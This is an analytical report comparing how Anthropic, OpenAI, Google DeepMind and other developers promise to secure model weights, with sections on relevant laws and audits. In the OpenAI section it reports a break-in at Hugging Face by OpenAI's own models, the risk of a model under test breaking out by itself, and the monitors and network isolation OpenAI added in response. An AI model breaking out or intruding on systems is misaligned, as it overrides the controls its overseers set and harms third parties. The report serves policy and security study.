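Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with comparable resources. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", having previously excluded only insiders working for a state.

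Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not cover these insiders, who are the people best placed to take the weights, while RAND's SL3 covers employees with real access. ASL-3 does cover all other insiders, whom Anthropic calls basic. Ding, who took documents about chips and data centres, would probably have been a basic insider.

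Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the reasoning in its list of past changes. The danger from biological weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing questions that gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely than a theft to lead to such widespread use. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the total risk.

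The weakness in this argument is that one thief can supply everyone. One person with a legitimate copy of LLaMA made it available to anyone who could use a torrent. Anthropic could answer that an employee is more likely to sell stolen weights than to give them away, and that two-party control hinders a lone insider whether or not the policy promises it. Even so, the company narrowed its promise on insiders 14 months after the Ding indictment, which suggests that the case had not alarmed it.

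Anthropic had narrowed another promise in October 2024, when it dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 standard, saying that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Three months later OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek for possible distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

### Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors

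In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Alone, it will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It says it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

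Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped to build better defences while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announced the rewrite, also cites RAND's conclusion that SL5 is not currently possible. But each company can use the same argument to wait for the others. Anthropic responded to this problem with promises that take effect if competitors behave in certain ways.

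Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay further work until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their protections, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

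Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguard is the closest any developer has come to committing in writing to respond to rivals. But it applies when a competitor improves its security, so a theft at a competitor would not trigger it. Anthropic also needs strong evidence of the improvement, which it will rarely have while companies keep their defences secret.

Anthropic now sets dated security goals in a public roadmap. In February 2026 it planned projects to test whether it could work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. On 5 May it postponed the first stage from mid-May to the end of September and moved people to ordinary security improvements across the company. It said this work would do more for safety, and that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

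Anthropic made this change five weeks after it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, and two weeks after Bloomberg reported on unauthorised access to Mythos. Both incidents could have made everyday security look more urgent, but Anthropic did not mention either. If they did prompt the change, Anthropic was responding to problems with its own security, not a rival's.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that by October the company had built trial versions of isolated working environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It had also built a system to check that answers came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal a tampered model. Anthropic (2026) aims to finish "a strong majority" of its wider list of improvements by July 2027. In October it added the physical security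 of data centres to that list because it was building more of its own.

Anthropic made a smaller change to its policy in July 2026. Until then, it had promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 people, while everyone else gets a version with a few deletions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive. The restriction would not have prevented any of Anthropic's known leaks, which came through a publishing tool, a website and a vendor, although it is the kind a company might adopt after a leak.

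### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and dangerous models

OpenAI's promises also depend on what its models can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a set of security controls during development for any model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what security would be enough. The framework does not use RAND's security levels, and it does not appear to name any attackers as outside its scope.

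OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promises to raise its own standards if a rival does better.

In footnotes, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its internal reports and says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks. This is good evidence that developers read and borrow from each other's frameworks. But the borrowing concerned procedure, and no theft prompted it.

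On 8 July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security, which insiders linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI's own framework may have been another cause. OpenAI later said that in June 2025, as its models approached the framework's High threshold for biology, it deployed additional security controls, which the framework required. These controls may account for some of the changes the newspaper described, but OpenAI has not specified what they were.

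AI that can find software flaws gives developers still more reason to improve security. Thieves can use a stolen model to attack others, attackers may use similar models against the developer, and a model under test may break out by itself. OpenAI includes its own infrastructure among the possible targets in its definition of Critical cyber ability.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, gives two reasons for the company's new controls: Astra, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It describes the two as separate. OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that compromising one program would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Automated monitors watch the models, and staff must pause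 an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

This is also the best test of whether OpenAI would keep its promise to halt. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many Astra projects suspended until they met the new requirements. But some training of Astra continued under the strictest controls. OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise, because it had only "preliminary evidence" of a Critical model and had now specified the controls. A strict reader of the 2025 framework would have expected a full halt. OpenAI did accept delays that would hurt a company in a race, after its own models had created a danger.

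Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) then recommended a security level for each dangerous ability, to show where preventing weight theft mattered most. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raised the standard for models that people could misuse to a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

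The added protection against insiders came 11 weeks after Ding's conviction. A connection is plausible, because his trial had just made Google's failures public. But the measures protect model weights, which Ding did not take, and Google had known what he did for more than two years. If there was a connection, Google was responding to its own loss rather than a rival's. DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. It does not seem to make its own measures conditional on that.

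### The other developers

In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to protect models with high-risk abilities against insiders and most cybercrime groups. For more dangerous models, it says the necessary security needs further work and suggests physically limiting the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. xAI aims to stop motivated attackers who do not work for a state. Amazon promises to protect the weights of any model that crosses one of its danger thresholds, but does not say which attackers it aims to stop.

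In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and to protect the model against hacking and theft. For a critical-risk model, it restricts access to a small number of experts but promises protection only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The thresholds also depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a disaster, so a rival's equally capable model could keep Meta's below them.

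Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework by the Paris deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies, not including Mistral. Mistral has since signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires a framework.

| Developer | Main security promise | Attackers not covered | Condition on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
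| Anthropic | Keep or improve ASL-3 | States that target it; insiders with access to weights | SL4 is only a recommendation for the whole industry; will try to match better safeguards |
| OpenAI | Security controls at High; halt at Critical until it has a standard | None listed | May relax if a rival releases a risky model unprotected |
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ for misuse risks | State attackers | Says the full benefit needs industry-wide adoption |
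| Microsoft | Stop most cybercriminals and insiders | State attackers, for high-risk models | None found |
| xAI | Stop motivated non-state attackers | State attackers | None found |
| Amazon | Protect models past a danger threshold | None listed | None found |
| Meta | Protect high-risk models from hacking and theft | None listed | Indirect, through its thresholds |
| Mistral | Follow the EU code | Depends on the goal it sets | None found |

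None of these frameworks appears to cite a leak or theft. By itself, this is only weak evidence that such incidents didn't prompt the changes, since a company's lawyers would probably delete a remark about a rival's breach. But the companies explained many of their changes, and they nearly always cited the abilities of new models.

### What the law requires

Legal duties on weight security are recent, and none existed when the first frameworks appeared.

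| Rule | Duty on model weights | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general models; under the code, a security goal that covers outsiders and insiders | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights against people inside and outside it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
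| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to the company. Each signatory sets its own security goal, so the code does not impose a particular RAND level. The measures the code suggests include encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them.

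The rules differ more on what a company must report. Under the EU code, a signatory must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights. California gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. New York will give companies 72 hours to report.

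In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. Even under that definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the 2023 intrusion, because the hacker took no weights, and Google would not have had to report Ding's theft. Rivals also don't learn about an incident reported to a government office unless the office shares the information.

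California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Serious protection would cost a frontier developer much more than a million dollars, so California's law probably works mainly by requiring companies to make written promises that the state can enforce.

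The laws have clearly affected what companies publish, but it is less clear that they have changed companies' practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach and that some of its internal work went beyond the legal requirements. Companies also influenced the laws, since GovAI notes that their voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for all three. The companies had made the promises that politicians turned into legal duties mainly because of what their models might soon be able to do.

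### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on the White House promises and covers all 16 signatories. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered each question for each company, using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in about 76 per cent of cases, and the whole group settled the rest.

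Three of the questions were about weights: whether the company described its security practices for them, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, met none. The average score for weight security was the lowest of the eight promises, and the average across all eight was 53 per cent.

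Wang and colleagues give that average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores. Three companies had two points each, and the remaining two, Google and Amazon, scored below them but above zero, so they had one point each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7 per cent.

The study measures what companies disclosed. Only Anthropic got the point for an insider-threat programme. Google scored zero on that item, although the Ding case showed that it had systems for spotting suspicious behaviour by employees, even if they worked poorly against Ding.

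A few signatories also scored low partly because they hardly develop their own models, so the promise fits them poorly. The study stops at the end of 2024, before ASL-3 and several of the frameworks. The researchers accept that full openness about weight security could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company met each of the three questions, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

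In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said the promises were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The promises had no deadline and no arrangement for checking whether companies kept them.

Broad safety ratings give little evidence of whether developers tightened security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, but the grades cover a company's whole approach to safety. A company could raise its grade by publishing better risk assessments without making its weights any harder to steal.

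### Audits and estimates of actual security

Companies do pay outsiders to examine their security. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it held several standard security certificates, some of which required an audit, and that it hired specialists to try to break in. Outside auditors had also reviewed its first design for ASL-3 and made suggestions that Anthropic called important. It did not publish the audits. The certificates show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not that it could stop a determined gang from copying a particular file.

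Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent had security or "security-adjacent" jobs. That narrowly meets the target, partly because of how Anthropic counted.

The growth behind that figure started early. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022, recalled in a February 2024 talk that its whole security team had once been two people working part time. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen members and expected to double soon. Anthropic did this hiring before the public knew of the OpenAI intrusion or the Ding case. The LLaMA leak was public, but Anthropic did not give its weights to outside researchers, so it had little reason to hire in response.

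In the same talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), Ladish estimated that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, which is one source of that widely repeated claim. Ladish called the estimate an "informed guess", based on experience at Anthropic and conversations with RAND's researchers, and said that companies probably varied quite a bit. Nobody had inspected the companies to make the estimate. Ladish also noted that the remarks about Anthropic were an outsider's view and left out recent developments.

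The Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in December 2026. The two estimates suggest that the leading developers rose by less than one level in almost three years. Different people made the estimates using different evidence, so they don't support much more than that. Attackers also improved over the period, partly by using AI, so a company had to strengthen its defences just to keep its level.

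The companies' own promises also suggest that most of them lack defences against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic excludes state attackers from ASL-3, xAI aims only at non-state attackers, and Google DeepMind's Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2. None of these promises reaches SL4. A company could be better protected than it promises, but it would be odd for most of them to have such defences and publish policies that leave out these attackers.

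Ladish offered an economic reason for the gap. The risk of losing valuable property to theft might be enough to make a developer pay for SL3, and in some cases SL4. He also guessed that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind those that didn't.

Developers reply that outsiders can't see the controls that matter. Anthropic removes parts of its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and OpenAI has withheld details of how it detects intruders. This is a fair defence against a low score for disclosure, but it can't show that the hidden controls are good. An outside reviewer could examine them in confidence and publish only a verdict.

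Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. It has also promised that another company will check each year whether it follows its own policy. That check will cover procedures, such as whether Anthropic published its reports on time, but not whether anyone could steal the model weights.
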